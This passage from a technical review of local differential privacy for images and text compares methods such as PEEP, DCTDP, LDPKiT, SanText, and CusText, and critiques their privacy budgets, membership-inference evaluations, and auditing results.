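Another way to reduce the noise is to describe each image with fewer numbers. *Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy* (Chamikara, Bertok and colleagues, 2020) does this with eigenfaces, the main patterns of variation in a set of faces. Each face becomes the average face plus a weighted sum of these patterns. The paper's method, PEEP, adds Laplace noise to this compressed version on the user's device, both for training and for recognition. In one example at ε = 8, accuracy fell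 from 85% to 79%.

A few dozen weights need much less noise than thousands of pixels, but compression discards detail that could help tell people apart. The devices also need a common set of eigenfaces, which must be computed from face images that are either public or have their own privacy budget.

Published accounts differ on what ε covers in PEEP. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes PEEP as splitting the budget equally among the eigenfaces, in which case ε would cover the whole compressed image. Cao and colleagues ran PEEP with ε = 5 for each component, so the total grew with the number of components. Their tests, in which PEEP reached 98.4% accuracy on LFW and 87.5% on AgeDB-30, therefore did not measure its accuracy at a total ε of 5.

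Ji and colleagues' own method, DCTDP, enlarges each face image eightfold, divides it into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients per colour channel. The first coefficient in each channel is the block's average level. These averages hold 91.6% of the image's energy and matter greatly to a human viewer but little to the recognition network, so DCTDP deletes them. It adds Laplace noise to the remaining 189 coefficients in each of the 112 × 112 blocks. During training, the network learns how to divide the privacy budget among these coefficients.

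In Cao and colleagues' tests, DCTDP reached 99.5% on LFW and 94.4% on AgeDB-30 with an average budget of 0.5 per coefficient. An image has about 2.37 million coefficients, so the total budget is about 1.19 million. Ji and colleagues use a version of the definition in which the bound shrinks for images that are close together, but this hardly helps, because the bound is still about 1,190 even if no coefficient differs by more than a thousandth of its range. Their training set, VGGFace2, has an average of about 360 photographs per person, which raises the worst-case bound for a person by that factor.

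The guarantee has another gap if the training photographs are private, because the stated ε does not cover the information used to set the noise. The network learns how to divide the budget by reducing its errors on the training faces, and the noise scales depend on the highest and lowest coefficients in the data. A collector could avoid this gap by using public images for both steps.

The *LDP-Slicing* supplement converts DCTDP's budget to 189 × 0.5 = 94.5 per pixel and concludes that LDP-Slicing's ε of 20 is about 4.7 times stricter. This omits LDP-Slicing's wavelet step, which raises 20 to 80. The figure for DCTDP is probably too low as well, because enlarging an image has to blend neighbouring pixels, so one original pixel affects several blocks. Without blending, each block would be a single flat colour, with no detail left after DCTDP deletes the average. The ratio of 4.7 therefore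 doesn't reliably show which method protects a pixel better.

### Noisy images with noisy labels

*LDPKiT* (Li, Mehta and Lie, 2024) considers someone who wants a remote model to label private images, such as a small clinic using a larger hospital's classifier. The clinic adds Laplace noise to each image once before sending it. A model trained on clean images mislabels most of these noisy ones.

LDPKiT recovers much of the lost accuracy by training a second model on the clinic's own computer. It averages every ordered pair of noisy images, about 2.2 million pairs from 1,500 images, and sends the averages to the remote model for labeling. The local model trains on these noisy images and unreliable labels, then classifies the original images without sending them anywhere. All of this is post-processing, so the privacy guarantee stays the same. Li and colleagues also tried adding more random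 noise to each image instead of averaging pairs. The table shows accuracy on the private images with ResNet-18, a small network, as the local model.

| Dataset | ε | Remote model, noisy images | Local model, extra noise | Local model, averaged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2 | 21.1% | 84.9% | 84.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.25 | 11.9% | 54.9% | 82.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 2 | 28.7% | 68.5% | 81.8% |
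| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 10 | 28.7% | 43.9% | 82.1% |

On clean images, the remote model was 94.7% accurate for house numbers, 93.3% for clothing and 86.2% for tissue slides. Li and colleagues suggest that averaged pairs work better because they stay closer to the real images than pictures with extra noise do. Their measurements supported this in 69% of the comparisons, but they acknowledge that it does not fully explain the gain.

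Much of the local model's ability comes from the remote one, which was trained on tens of thousands of clean images of the same kind. LDPKiT therefore does not show that noisy images alone can train an accurate model. The noisy images are also essential. When Li and colleagues used images of house numbers to copy a clothing classifier, or images of clothing to copy a house-number classifier, the local model did no better than chance.

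Li and colleagues state that ε covers a whole image, but their measurements suggest that it covers only one colour value. A tissue slide has 2,352 colour values, so a whole-image guarantee at ε = 10 would need Laplace noise of scale 235 on values between 0 and 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.013 for the averaged images. Noise of scale 0.1, enough for one value at ε = 10, would leave an error of about 0.01 after averaging two images. If ε covers one value, the worst-case bound for the whole image is about 23,500 for a tissue slide at ε = 10 and 6,100 for a house number at ε = 2.

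They also tested whether an attacker could reconstruct the private pictures, using an image-generating model trained on clean images. The reconstructions were generally less similar to the originals than the noisy images were. But this attack started from averaged pairs, and Li and colleagues show that the remote provider can recover the noisy version of a single image. Adding the average of images 1 and 2 to the average of images 1 and 3, then subtracting the average of images 2 and 3, gives the noisy version of image 1. This does not break the formal guarantee, but it gives an attacker a cleaner starting point than the averaged pairs. The provider could also train a new classifier on noisy images, so the low accuracy of its existing model does not show how much it could learn from them.

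## Training on text whose words were replaced at random

A 100-word message has far fewer words than a photograph has pixels, but each word has tens of thousands of possible values. Randomized response over a vocabulary of 65,713 words would keep the true word 25% of the time at ε = 10 and 0.004% of the time at ε = 1. Every other word would be an equally likely replacement, so "excellent" would become "tractor" as often as "superb". Most methods for randomizing text therefore favour replacements with similar meanings, but they usually satisfy a weaker definition of privacy.

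### From a word to a nearby word

Feyisetan, Drake and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving Textual Analysis via Calibrated Multivariate Perturbations*, describe a method that much later work builds on. It uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a point in a space of, for example, 50 or 300 dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The method handles each word in three steps:

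1. Look up the word's point in the embedding.
2. Move the point in a random direction by a random distance. The average distance is the number of dimensions divided by ε.
3. Output the word whose point is closest to the new position.

When the noise leaves words unchanged about 5% of the time, it replaces "hockey" with words such as "futsal" or "broomball". At about 30%, typical replacements are "nhl" and "hockeydb". In the paper's scenario, a trusted company collects one word from each user and adds the noise before an analyst sees the data. Later researchers ran the same procedure on the user's device and applied it to whole documents.

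Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, ran the method on emails from the energy company Enron, using a 300-dimensional embedding. One email begins as follows:

| Version | Opening words |
|---|---|
| Original | talked to karen. thought we'd do bolinas weekend after your b-day |
| ε = 20 per word | talked expand karen. thought we'd do bolinas tomorrow before deliver b-day |
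| ε = 1 per word | tabloid collingwood mules. privileges voyeur'd ft bolinas studios ml vanilla b-day |

The average step is 300 units long at ε = 1 and 15 units long at ε = 20. A step of 15 units often still yields the original word, because in 300 dimensions most of a random step doesn't move the point closer to any other word.

### Metric differential privacy

The guarantee behind this method is metric differential privacy, in which the bound depends on how far apart two inputs are. For any two words x and x′ and any output y,

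Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) = y],

where d is the distance between the two words in the embedding. Moving the starting point by a distance d changes the density of the noise at any position by a factor of at most e^(εd). Picking the nearest word is post-processing, so the bound still holds for the output. If every pair of different words were exactly 1 apart, this would be the ordinary local definition.

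If ε = 3, the probability of any given output can differ by a factor of at most 4.5 between two original words that are 0.5 apart, and by a factor of up to 66 million between two that are 6 apart. An observer may therefore be unsure whether the original word was "hockey" or "lacrosse" but almost certain that it concerned sport. Revealing the subject may be acceptable for a film review, but in a message to a doctor the subject is often what needs to stay private.

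A metric ε also means different things in different embeddings. Doubling all the coordinates of an embedding doubles every distance, so the same ε then allows the square of the original factor. The average step grows with the number of dimensions, and at ε = 10 it is 5 units long in 50 dimensions and 30 in 300. Feyisetan and colleagues say they do not claim privacy in the classical sense.

To convert a metric ε into an ordinary one, the user multiplies it by the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary. Chen, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *A Customized Text Sanitization Mechanism with Differential Privacy*, applied this conversion to a method called SanText. A model trained on SanText's output classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.6% accuracy at a metric ε of 3. At an ordinary ε of 3, its accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as random guessing.

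### How length raises the total

By composition, the budgets of the words in a message add up. If each word in a 100-word message has an ordinary ε of 10, the total is 1,000, which puts no practical limit on what an observer could learn from the message. Keeping the total at 1 would leave 0.01 per word and turn the message into almost pure noise.

Real documents are often longer. In the data that Meisenbacher and colleagues used, emails averaged 77 words, restaurant or shop reviews 209 and posts on a mental-health forum 305. With a privacy budget of 10 per word, the totals would be about 770, 2,090 and 3,050.

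Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that the metric definition hides this growth. The distance between two texts is the sum of the distances between their words, so both the distance and the leakage it permits increase with length, while the stated ε stays the same. They compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today". Adding "and will get a coffee" to both would probably increase the distance, because more words are misaligned, although the difference in style is the same.

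### What word-by-word noise leaves behind

Mattern and colleagues also show that the guarantee covers only texts of equal length. The method returns as many words as it receives, so a 12-word reply can never produce the same output as a 300-word complaint, and no finite ε can satisfy the definition of local differential privacy for that pair.

The method also cannot add noise to a word that has no vector in the embedding, and leaving such a word unchanged breaks the privacy guarantee. This probably explains why "bolinas" and "b-day" remained in the Enron email even at ε = 1. Unusual place names and nicknames can be among the most identifying words in a message.

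The noise also damages grammar, because it replaces each word without regard to its neighbours. In tests with a 50-dimensional embedding, 17.3% of words changed part of speech at ε = 8 and 7.8% at ε = 10. Sentence structure stays largely the same, however, so habits of word order and sentence length can still identify the writer.

To measure this, Mattern and colleagues collected film reviews from IMDb and business reviews from Yelp, using the ten most active users in each dataset. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, as two classifiers, one to identify the author of a randomized review and one to classify its sentiment. They trained both on text with the same kind of noise. The scores below run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect predictions.

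| Metric ε per word | IMDb author | IMDb sentiment | Yelp author | Yelp sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| No noise | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

On IMDb at ε = 8, the noise harmed the intended use more than the attack, with the sentiment classifier keeping 52% of its original score and the attacker keeping 81%. An attacker trained only on the original reviews scored just 0.20 at the same ε. Many earlier privacy tests used such an attacker, which made the protection look much stronger than it was.

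In 2025 experiments by Meisenbacher and colleagues, the words of a Yelp review were close to random at ε = 1 with 300-dimensional word embeddings. An attacker who trained on similar noisy reviews still picked the right author out of ten 73.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for always naming the most frequent author. The attacker was probably using features that the noise does not change, such as punctuation, length and words missing from the embedding.

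### Shorter lists of replacements

One response to the poor accuracy is to choose the replacement word directly instead of adding noise in hundreds of dimensions. *Differential Privacy for Text Analytics via Natural Text Sanitization* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2021) introduces SanText, which does this. The probability that it replaces word x with word y is proportional to e^(−ε·d(x, y)/2), so nearby words are the most likely replacements. In the paper's tests on film-review sentiment, accuracy was 51.0% at a metric ε of 1, 58.4% at 2 and 83.7% at 3, compared with 92.5% without noise. Feyisetan's method stayed below 54% at all three values.

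A variant called SanText+ treats the most common tenth of the vocabulary as harmless and usually leaves those words unchanged. These words make up most of an ordinary text. But frequency is a poor guide to what is private. Yue and colleagues note that "breast cancer" would count as harmless in a collection of texts by breast-cancer patients. An outsider could then learn from the unprotected words that the writer was a patient.

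CusText, a method from Chen and colleagues, allows fewer possible replacements for each word. It divides the vocabulary into groups of similar words, 20 per group by default, and replaces each word with one from its own group, favouring the closest. CusText+ also leaves stopwords such as "the" unchanged. The table gives results at an ordinary ε of 3 per word for three tasks: classifying film reviews, deciding whether a passage answers a question, and rating the similarity of medical sentences. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings.

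| Method | Sentiment | Question and passage | Medical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 50.1% | 50.4% | 0.04 |
| Feyisetan's method | 50.3% | 53.7% | 0.04 |
| SanText | 50.9% | 53.6% | 0.11 |
| CusText | 70.3% | 71.3% | 0.52 |
| SanText+ | 72.6% | 74.9% | 0.54 |
| CusText+ | 76.8% | 77.4% | 0.62 |
| No noise | 90.5% | 91.0% | 0.76 |

SanText+ leaves common words unchanged, which raises accuracy by about 20 percentage points over SanText on both classification tasks. Most of what the model learns from SanText+ therefore comes from words with little or no protection.

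CusText's advantage over SanText also comes with a weaker guarantee. Its ε covers only pairs of words in the same group, and the output always reveals the group. If "superb" appears in the randomized text, the original word must be one of the 20 in its group. CusText therefore has no finite ε under the local definition applied to the whole vocabulary.

The model seems to learn mainly from the groups. At ε = 1, the closest word in a group is at most 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as the most distant one, so CusText returns the true word only 5% to 8% of the time. Yet sentiment accuracy is 69.9%, almost the same as at ε = 3.

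Both methods protect a word less when it is repeated, because each occurrence gets fresh noise. Chen and colleagues estimated how many randomized copies of a word an observer would need to identify it with 95% confidence. For four test words under SanText, the observer would need 1,300 to 3,200 copies at a metric ε of 1, but only one to four at ε = 3, where the trained model becomes useful. Under CusText, the observer would need 80 to 110 copies at ε = 3 and five to eight at ε = 8. A patient's name may easily occur four times in a medical note, which gives the observer four copies if the context shows that they refer to the same person.

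Yue and colleagues also assume that the collector has the correct label for each training text, so the labels get no privacy protection. If the texts are film reviews, the collector knows whether each writer liked the film, however much noise the words contain.

### Rewriting the whole text

A language model can change sentence structure and length as well as words. Mattern and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to paraphrase. It writes the new text one word at a time, scoring every candidate and choosing one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T). A higher value of T, the temperature, makes the choice more random. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, each choice satisfies an ordinary ε of 2/T. The guarantee covers any two original texts, even of different lengths, but the total ε grows with the number of words written.

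On IMDb, the paraphrases had an author score of 0.62 to 0.66 and a sentiment score of 0.40 to 0.43. Word-by-word noise at ε = 8 gave a similar sentiment score, 0.37, but a higher author score, 0.79. Paraphrasing therefore balanced privacy and usefulness better in this test.

The stated budgets for the paraphrases are hard to believe, though. At ε = 0.1 and with scores between 0 and 1, no candidate could be more than about 1.1 times as likely as any other. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word pieces, so its output would be close to random. Yet the published example at ε = 0.1 begins "There is a cute store." The results also barely changed as the stated ε rose from 0.05 to 10. The scores probably had a much wider range than 0 to 1, which would make the true ε larger.

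DP-Prompt, a 2023 method, uses the same principle without special training. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* that the method uses a language model on the user's side to paraphrase a document and randomizes the choice of each word. Its privacy budget also depends on the range of the scores. If the user clipped the scores to a range of 10 and set T to 1, each word would have an ε of 20, and a 100-word paraphrase would have a total ε of 2,000.

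### Why some tasks tolerate the noise better

Feyisetan and colleagues trained models on randomized text and tested them on ordinary text. They reported a performance loss of under 2% for classifying IMDb reviews as positive or negative. Answering insurance questions was the most sensitive of their three tasks.

A long review usually contains many words that show the reviewer's opinion. If the noise turns "superb" into "brilliant", the sentiment is unchanged, and if it turns one "superb" into "actor", the other words still show the sentiment. The insurance questions averaged only seven words, and changing one of them can change the answer. A nearby word may belong to the same topic and still be wrong, as when "water damage" becomes "fire damage".

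Evidence from prompts supports this explanation. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) either deleted private details from requests to a language model or replaced them with invented ones. In tasks that depended on correct facts, invented health details reduced answer quality far more than deletion did. When users wanted a sympathetic personal reply, invented details worked better than deletion. The study did not use differential privacy or train models on the altered text.

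Sentiment classification is not always robust to word replacement, however. In Yue and colleagues' test on short sentences from film reviews, accuracy was close to chance at small ε. Embeddings also tend to place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because people use them in similar sentences. When Chen and colleagues switched to an embedding designed to separate synonyms from other related words, CusText's accuracy rose by one to three percentage points at ε = 3 and below.

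Some reported robustness to noise comes from unbalanced data. Meisenbacher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model on randomized Yelp reviews, most of which were positive. Always answering "positive" gives about 93% accuracy. The model's accuracy was 95.7% without noise and between 93.2% and 94.1% with noise, for every method and budget, so it had learned almost nothing from most of the randomized versions.

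Their other training task was to sort mental-health posts into four categories, such as depression and anxiety. They tested SanText+, Feyisetan's method, a variant of Feyisetan's method that adapts the noise to sparse regions of the embedding (Mahalanobis), and a method that arranges words along a line and moves each one a random number of places (1-Diffractor). Feyisetan's method and the Mahalanobis variant used the same three metric budgets, but the other two methods had their own, so the columns do not compare all four methods at the same ε.

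| Method | Metric ε per word | Accuracy at lowest ε | At middle ε | At highest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText+ | 1, 2, 3 | 64.8% | 63.4% | 63.8% |
| Feyisetan's method | 1, 10, 20 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 1, 10, 20 | 63.4% | 65.7% | 71.4% |
| 1-Diffractor | 0.1, 1, 2 | 65.3% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

Accuracy without noise was 71.8%. An accuracy of 63.4% recurs, often with no variation between three training runs, so the models with that score probably always chose the most common category. The test set had only about 71 posts, and 1-Diffractor's apparent gain over the original text amounts to one post. The noise also changed very little at that setting. On the Yelp reviews, an adapted attacker identified the author of 1-Diffractor's output 93.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

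### Reconstruction by language models

In their 2025 study, Meisenbacher and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a language model could undo the noise. They assumed that the attacker knew the method and its privacy budget. The attacker randomized three texts, put the original and noisy versions into a prompt as examples, and asked a model to restore other noisy texts. The researchers tested this attack with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open models.

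With the Enron email at ε = 20, GPT-4o mini produced "Talked to Karen. Thought we'd do Bolinas tomorrow before delivering a birthday gift." The names and place are right, but the model invented the gift and the date from noisy words. At ε = 1, it wrote a fluent but unrelated text about Collingwood fans and jewellery. Across the datasets, the restored texts were usually closer in meaning to the originals than the noisy texts were.

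Restoration had opposite effects on two kinds of attacker. The table shows how often each identified the author of text altered by Feyisetan's method, before and after GPT-4o mini rewrote it. The Yelp attacker trained on texts processed the same way, while the Enron attacker trained on original emails.

| Texts | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, noisy | 73.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 95.0% |
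| Yelp, rewritten | 25.6% | 50.6% | 76.5% | – |
| Enron, noisy | 7.0% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Enron, rewritten | 9.9% | 23.1% | 29.5% | – |

Rewriting made the strange text resemble the emails the Enron attacker had learned from again. It probably removed clues that the Yelp attacker used, such as punctuation and length. Adapted attackers also did slightly worse on the rewritten Enron emails.

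Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend rewriting randomized text as a last step before releasing it. Rewriting is post-processing, so it leaves the formal guarantee unchanged as long as the examples in the prompt are not private. But it can hide clues only from people who never receive the noisy version, because an attacker who has that version can attack it directly or rewrite it first, whichever works better. In the local setting, users would have to run the rewriting model on their own devices, since a remote provider would see the noisy text.

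The effect on classifier accuracy is less clear. After rewriting at ε = 1, accuracy on the mental-health posts fell from 63.4% to 53.5%. Neither figure varied between training runs, so both classifiers may have chosen the most common category in different sets of test posts, and the rewriting may not have caused the fall. The attack results also have a limitation, because all the datasets are public and the language models may have seen some of the original texts during their own training.

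### Randomizing individual characters

Batan Arachchige and colleagues deliberately rely on this ability to restore text. Their method applies randomized response to every character except spaces, choosing from 94 printable characters. A remote language model then corrects the text and carries out the user's request. The model should be able to restore common words from context, but not rare names or telephone numbers. In one example, it restored "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence", but when the noise changed the name "Harlan" to "W_rlan", the model changed it to "Halld".

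At ε = 5 per character, randomized response keeps each character 61% of the time. A random six-letter string then survives intact only 5% of the time, even though its total budget is already 30. At ε = 6 per character, it survives 29% of the time. A 500-character message at ε = 5 per character has a total ε of 2,500, so the stated protection for the whole message is no stronger than with word-level noise.

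In tests on medical notes and Enron emails, language models recovered ordinary words from the noisy texts much more often than names and other personal identifiers, which they recovered at close to the rate expected for random strings. Their summaries of the noisy texts were also closer to summaries of the originals than when a word-level method added the noise at a similar level of measured privacy.

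These tests used prompts rather than training data, so they do not show how accurate a model trained on the restored text would be. The method also depends on private words being rare. But "diabetes" and "pregnant" are common words that a language model can restore easily, and in a medical note they may be what the patient wants to hide.

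## Membership attacks on models trained with large local epsilon

Many of the image and text methods above have budgets in the hundreds or thousands for a whole record, which guarantee almost no privacy. Bernau, Robl and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Local and Central Differential Privacy Using Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that budgets this large can still protect people in practice. They ran membership inference attacks on models trained with local noise at a very large ε and with central noise at an ε near 1. The attacks had similarly little success against both, so they recommend local noise as an alternative to central noise despite its larger ε.

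### Two attacks and five datasets

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the finished model and read the probability it gives to each class. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on similar data, choosing which records each one trains on. The attacker then trains a classifier to tell from a model's output whether a record was in that model's training data. Networks usually make more confident predictions on their training examples, so this classifier can pick out likely members of the real training set.

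In a white-box attack, the attacker also has the model's weights and can compute the loss and gradient for any record. Bernau and colleagues assume that this attacker knows half of the training records and uses them as examples. Even so, the white-box attack scored only 3% to 5% higher than the black-box attack.

The 2021 paper reports white-box results for four datasets. A preprint, *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2020), covers both attacks and a fifth dataset, the collaboration graphs.

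| Data | Training records | Inputs | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital stays | 10,000 | up to 6,382 yes-or-no facts about a patient | main procedure, out of 100 to 300 |
| Purchases | 8,000 | 600 yes-or-no entries for products | customer group, out of 10 to 100 |
| Collaboration graphs | 2,500 | links between researchers | one of three fields of physics |
| Faces | 368 to 720 | 250 × 250 grey pixels | which of 20 to 100 people |
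| Skewed purchases | 200,000 including test records | 600 synthetic product entries | customer group, out of 10 to 100 |

The local noise came from randomized response on every yes-or-no input, with an ε between 0.1 and 3, which keeps between 52% and 95% of the entries correct. For the faces, it was Laplace noise on each pixel, using Fan's pixelization formula without averaging the pixels into cells. The central noise came from DP-SGD and, for the faces, DP-Adam, which clips and adds noise in the same way but adapts the step size for each weight.

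### Where the attacks fell to chance

An attack score of 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect recognition. The table lists the values of ε at which Bernau and colleagues report that the score fell to about 0.5.

| Data | Inputs × ε for each | Total local ε | Central ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,382 × 1 | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Purchases | 600 × 0.1 | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
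| Collaboration graphs | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 62,500 × 0.1 | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

The pattern also holds when the attack scores above chance. With 50 customer groups in the purchases data, the attack scored 0.67 on a model trained without noise. It scored 0.58 both at a total local ε of 1,200 and at a central ε of 88, and 0.54 both at a total local ε of 600 and at a central ε of 1.8. On the hospital data with 300 procedures, a total local ε of about 19,000 was enough to reduce the score from 0.77 to 0.52.

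To compare this protection with its cost, Bernau and colleagues define a ratio φ:

φ = (share of the attack's success removed) / (share of the model's accuracy lost).

Both shares count only performance above random guessing, and φ is capped at 2. A value above 1 means the noise hurt the attack more than the model. On the hospital data, φ was about 1.5 for both kinds of noise when the attack reached chance level. The numerator is 1 at that point, so the model had lost about two thirds of its accuracy above guessing.

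On the face images, central noise reduced accuracy less than local noise did when each brought the attack to chance level. At that point φ was about 1.5 for central noise and 1.1 for local noise, which correspond to accuracy losses of 67% and 91%. With 50 people, central training at ε = 3.9 held the attack score to 0.52 while the model still recognised half of its training photographs. Local noise reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.57 while training accuracy was still 96%. The next noise setting reduced the score to 0.51, but training accuracy fell to 18%.

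### Problems with the totals

The local and central values in the table come from different accounting methods. Bernau and colleagues added up the ε values of the inputs for local noise, but used a tighter method for central noise that allows a small δ. The same kind of accounting would lower the total for the purchases data from 60 to roughly 11, because 600 very noisy answers are unlikely to all support the same conclusion. The hospital total would fall only to about 3,200. For central noise, they also set δ to 1/n, where n is the number of training records. δ should be far smaller than that, which would have given a larger central ε.

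The totals for faces and graphs are less reliable. In the published charts, the noise setting for faces runs from 10,000 down to 1, so multiplying it by 62,500 pixels cannot give 6,250. Multiplying by the number of pixels is also wrong for this kind of noise, because Bernau and colleagues set Fan's formula to cover any 250 pixels at once. The total for a whole image is therefore 250 times the setting, or 250 at the noisiest level. For the graphs, 2,000 is the largest number of links one researcher can have. The biggest graph has 2,000 people and about two million possible links, so the total for the whole graph can be far higher.

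None of the local totals includes the label. In the hospital data, the label is the patient's main procedure, which may be the most sensitive item in the record.

### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

The success of an attack gives a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack might do more damage. The stated ε gives an upper bound, which no attack can exceed. The true risk could lie anywhere between the two. Bernau and colleagues accept these bounds and conclude from the wide gap that the practical risk is far below the upper bound, but their experiments leave several reasons to doubt that it is near the lower bound.

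Many of the models had learned almost nothing, so a membership attack on them would fail whatever their privacy guarantee. With central noise at ε = 0.3, the hospital model for 300 procedures and the purchases model for 100 groups each classified only 2% of their own training records correctly. The collaboration graphs are also weak evidence that noise stops the attack, because the attack barely beat guessing there even without noise.

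An attack score can also be much too high, as it was on the skewed purchases data. With ten customer groups, the attack scored 0.97 under central noise at ε = 0.4, although that guarantee should limit the score to about 0.6. The likely cause is how the dataset was built. To imitate a retailer that trains on another shop's data, Bernau and colleagues made the training carts contain about 160 of the 600 products on average and the test carts about 320. An attacker could tell the two sets apart by counting products, without using the model. The better result for local noise than for central noise on this dataset is therefore not evidence that local noise hides membership better.

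Average scores can also hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose an attack recognised 20 of the 10,000 hospital patients with certainty and guessed about everyone else. Its score would be 0.504, close to chance. *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) describes an attack that infers people's private attributes from published US census statistics. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack detected 14% of the true cases, so it could single out some vulnerable people with high confidence.

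Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from even less testing. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports "effective protection" for synthetic health data made with central noise at ε = 10, because a simple attack that looks for the closest synthetic record failed on eight people. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* warns against generalising from such tests. The US Census Bureau used ε = 17.14 for part of the 2020 census and showed that a large ε could still protect against one attack, but the same ε would probably protect a different dataset to a different degree.

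### What the collector can see

The attacks by Bernau and colleagues target the published model. The collector received the records, so it does not need to infer membership, but it may want to learn the records' true content. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (2021) calls typical membership attacks unsuitable for local privacy in general, because the protection has to hold for anyone who observes a randomized record.

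At the hospital setting of ε = 1 per input, the membership attack on the model did no better than chance, but the noisy records the collector held were barely protected against comparison with patients' true records. Randomized response at this setting keeps 73% of the entries correct. If a noisy record came from one of two patients whose true records differ in 30 of the 6,382 entries, the collector can choose the patient whose record agrees with more of those 30 noisy entries and be right more than 99% of the time.

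In the purchases data at ε = 0.1 per input, by contrast, only 52% of the entries stay correct, so if two customers' carts differ in 100 products, the same comparison picks the right one only 69% of the time. The collector could therefore learn very different amounts in the two cases, even though attacks on both models score near 0.5.

This also affects the recommendation to use local noise. When people trust the collector, central noise is an option, and on most of the datasets it gave similar accuracy and attack scores with a far stronger proven guarantee. Without that trust, central noise is not an option, and the attacks on the model do not test the protection people need. The remaining argument for local noise, which Bernau and colleagues also make, is convenience, since the same noisy records can be reused for any number of models and with any optimizer.

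### Audits of the randomizers themselves

Attacking the noisy reports directly is a better test of local privacy. *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2023), which attacks a mechanism used by Apple, identifies only two earlier papers that had tested a local mechanism empirically.

Arcolezi and Gambs (2023), in *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, introduced a general audit called LDP-Auditor. It works as follows:

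1. Choose two possible true values, v₁ and v₂, and randomize each of them a million times.
2. Let an attacker guess the true value from each noisy report.
3. Count how often the attacker guesses v₁ when it is true (the true positive rate, TPR) and when the truth is v₂ (the false positive rate, FPR).
4. Compute ln((TPR − δ)/FPR), after adjusting both rates for sampling error. With 99% confidence, the real ε is at least this large.

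The audit found leakage close to the full stated ε for ordinary randomized response, the randomizer that Bernau and colleagues used on their tables. The low attack scores on their models therefore arise because each model combines thousands of records and because the totals assume two people who differ in every input, not because randomized response leaks less than its ε for each input.

Other randomizers leaked less than their stated ε under the same attacks. At a stated ε of 2, the audit measured at least 1 for the methods behind ALIBI and vector approximation, the label randomizers described earlier. Binary local hashing had the lowest result. It uses a random function to divide the possible values into two groups, and the person reports, with noise, which group contains their value. The measured ε stayed below 1 however large the stated one became, because even a truthful report leaves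 half of the possible values as candidates. Arcolezi and Gambs note that these gaps may also mean the attacks are not yet strong enough.

Repeatedly reporting the same value quickly weakened the protection these methods gave. For most of them, the measured ε reached about 12, the highest value detectable with a million trials, after 250 reports, each with fresh noise, at ε = 0.75 or more. Randomized response was the exception when there were many possible values, because most of its reports are wrong at a small ε.

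The audit also found a bug in a published software package. The program switched on random bits in a list, sometimes including the bit for the person's true value. It then switched on the true bit with the intended probability but never switched it off otherwise, so the bit was on too often. For one of the two affected methods, this raised ε from the stated 1 to about 1.55. An attack on a trained model probably wouldn't reveal such a small difference. The package's developers fixed the bug after Arcolezi and Gambs reported it.

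### The same epsilon with different risks

In *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2025), Arcolezi and Gambs derive formulas for how often an attacker can recover a true value from one noisy report. The attacker knows the randomizer and considers all values equally likely beforehand. With 100 possible values, the formulas give these success rates:

| Randomizer | ε = 2 | ε = 10 |
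|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| Optimized unary encoding | 4.2% | 50% |
| Binary local hashing | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Optimized unary encoding sends one bit for each possible value. The bit for the true value is 1 with probability 1/2, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 2, randomized response is the easiest of the three mechanisms to attack and the least accurate for estimating how common each value is. At ε = 10, it is the most accurate. Binary local hashing is still hard to attack at ε = 10, but its estimates have about 22,000 times the variance of those from randomized response. A single report can therefore carry little risk even when ε is large, but the risk is low because the mechanism discards most of the information.

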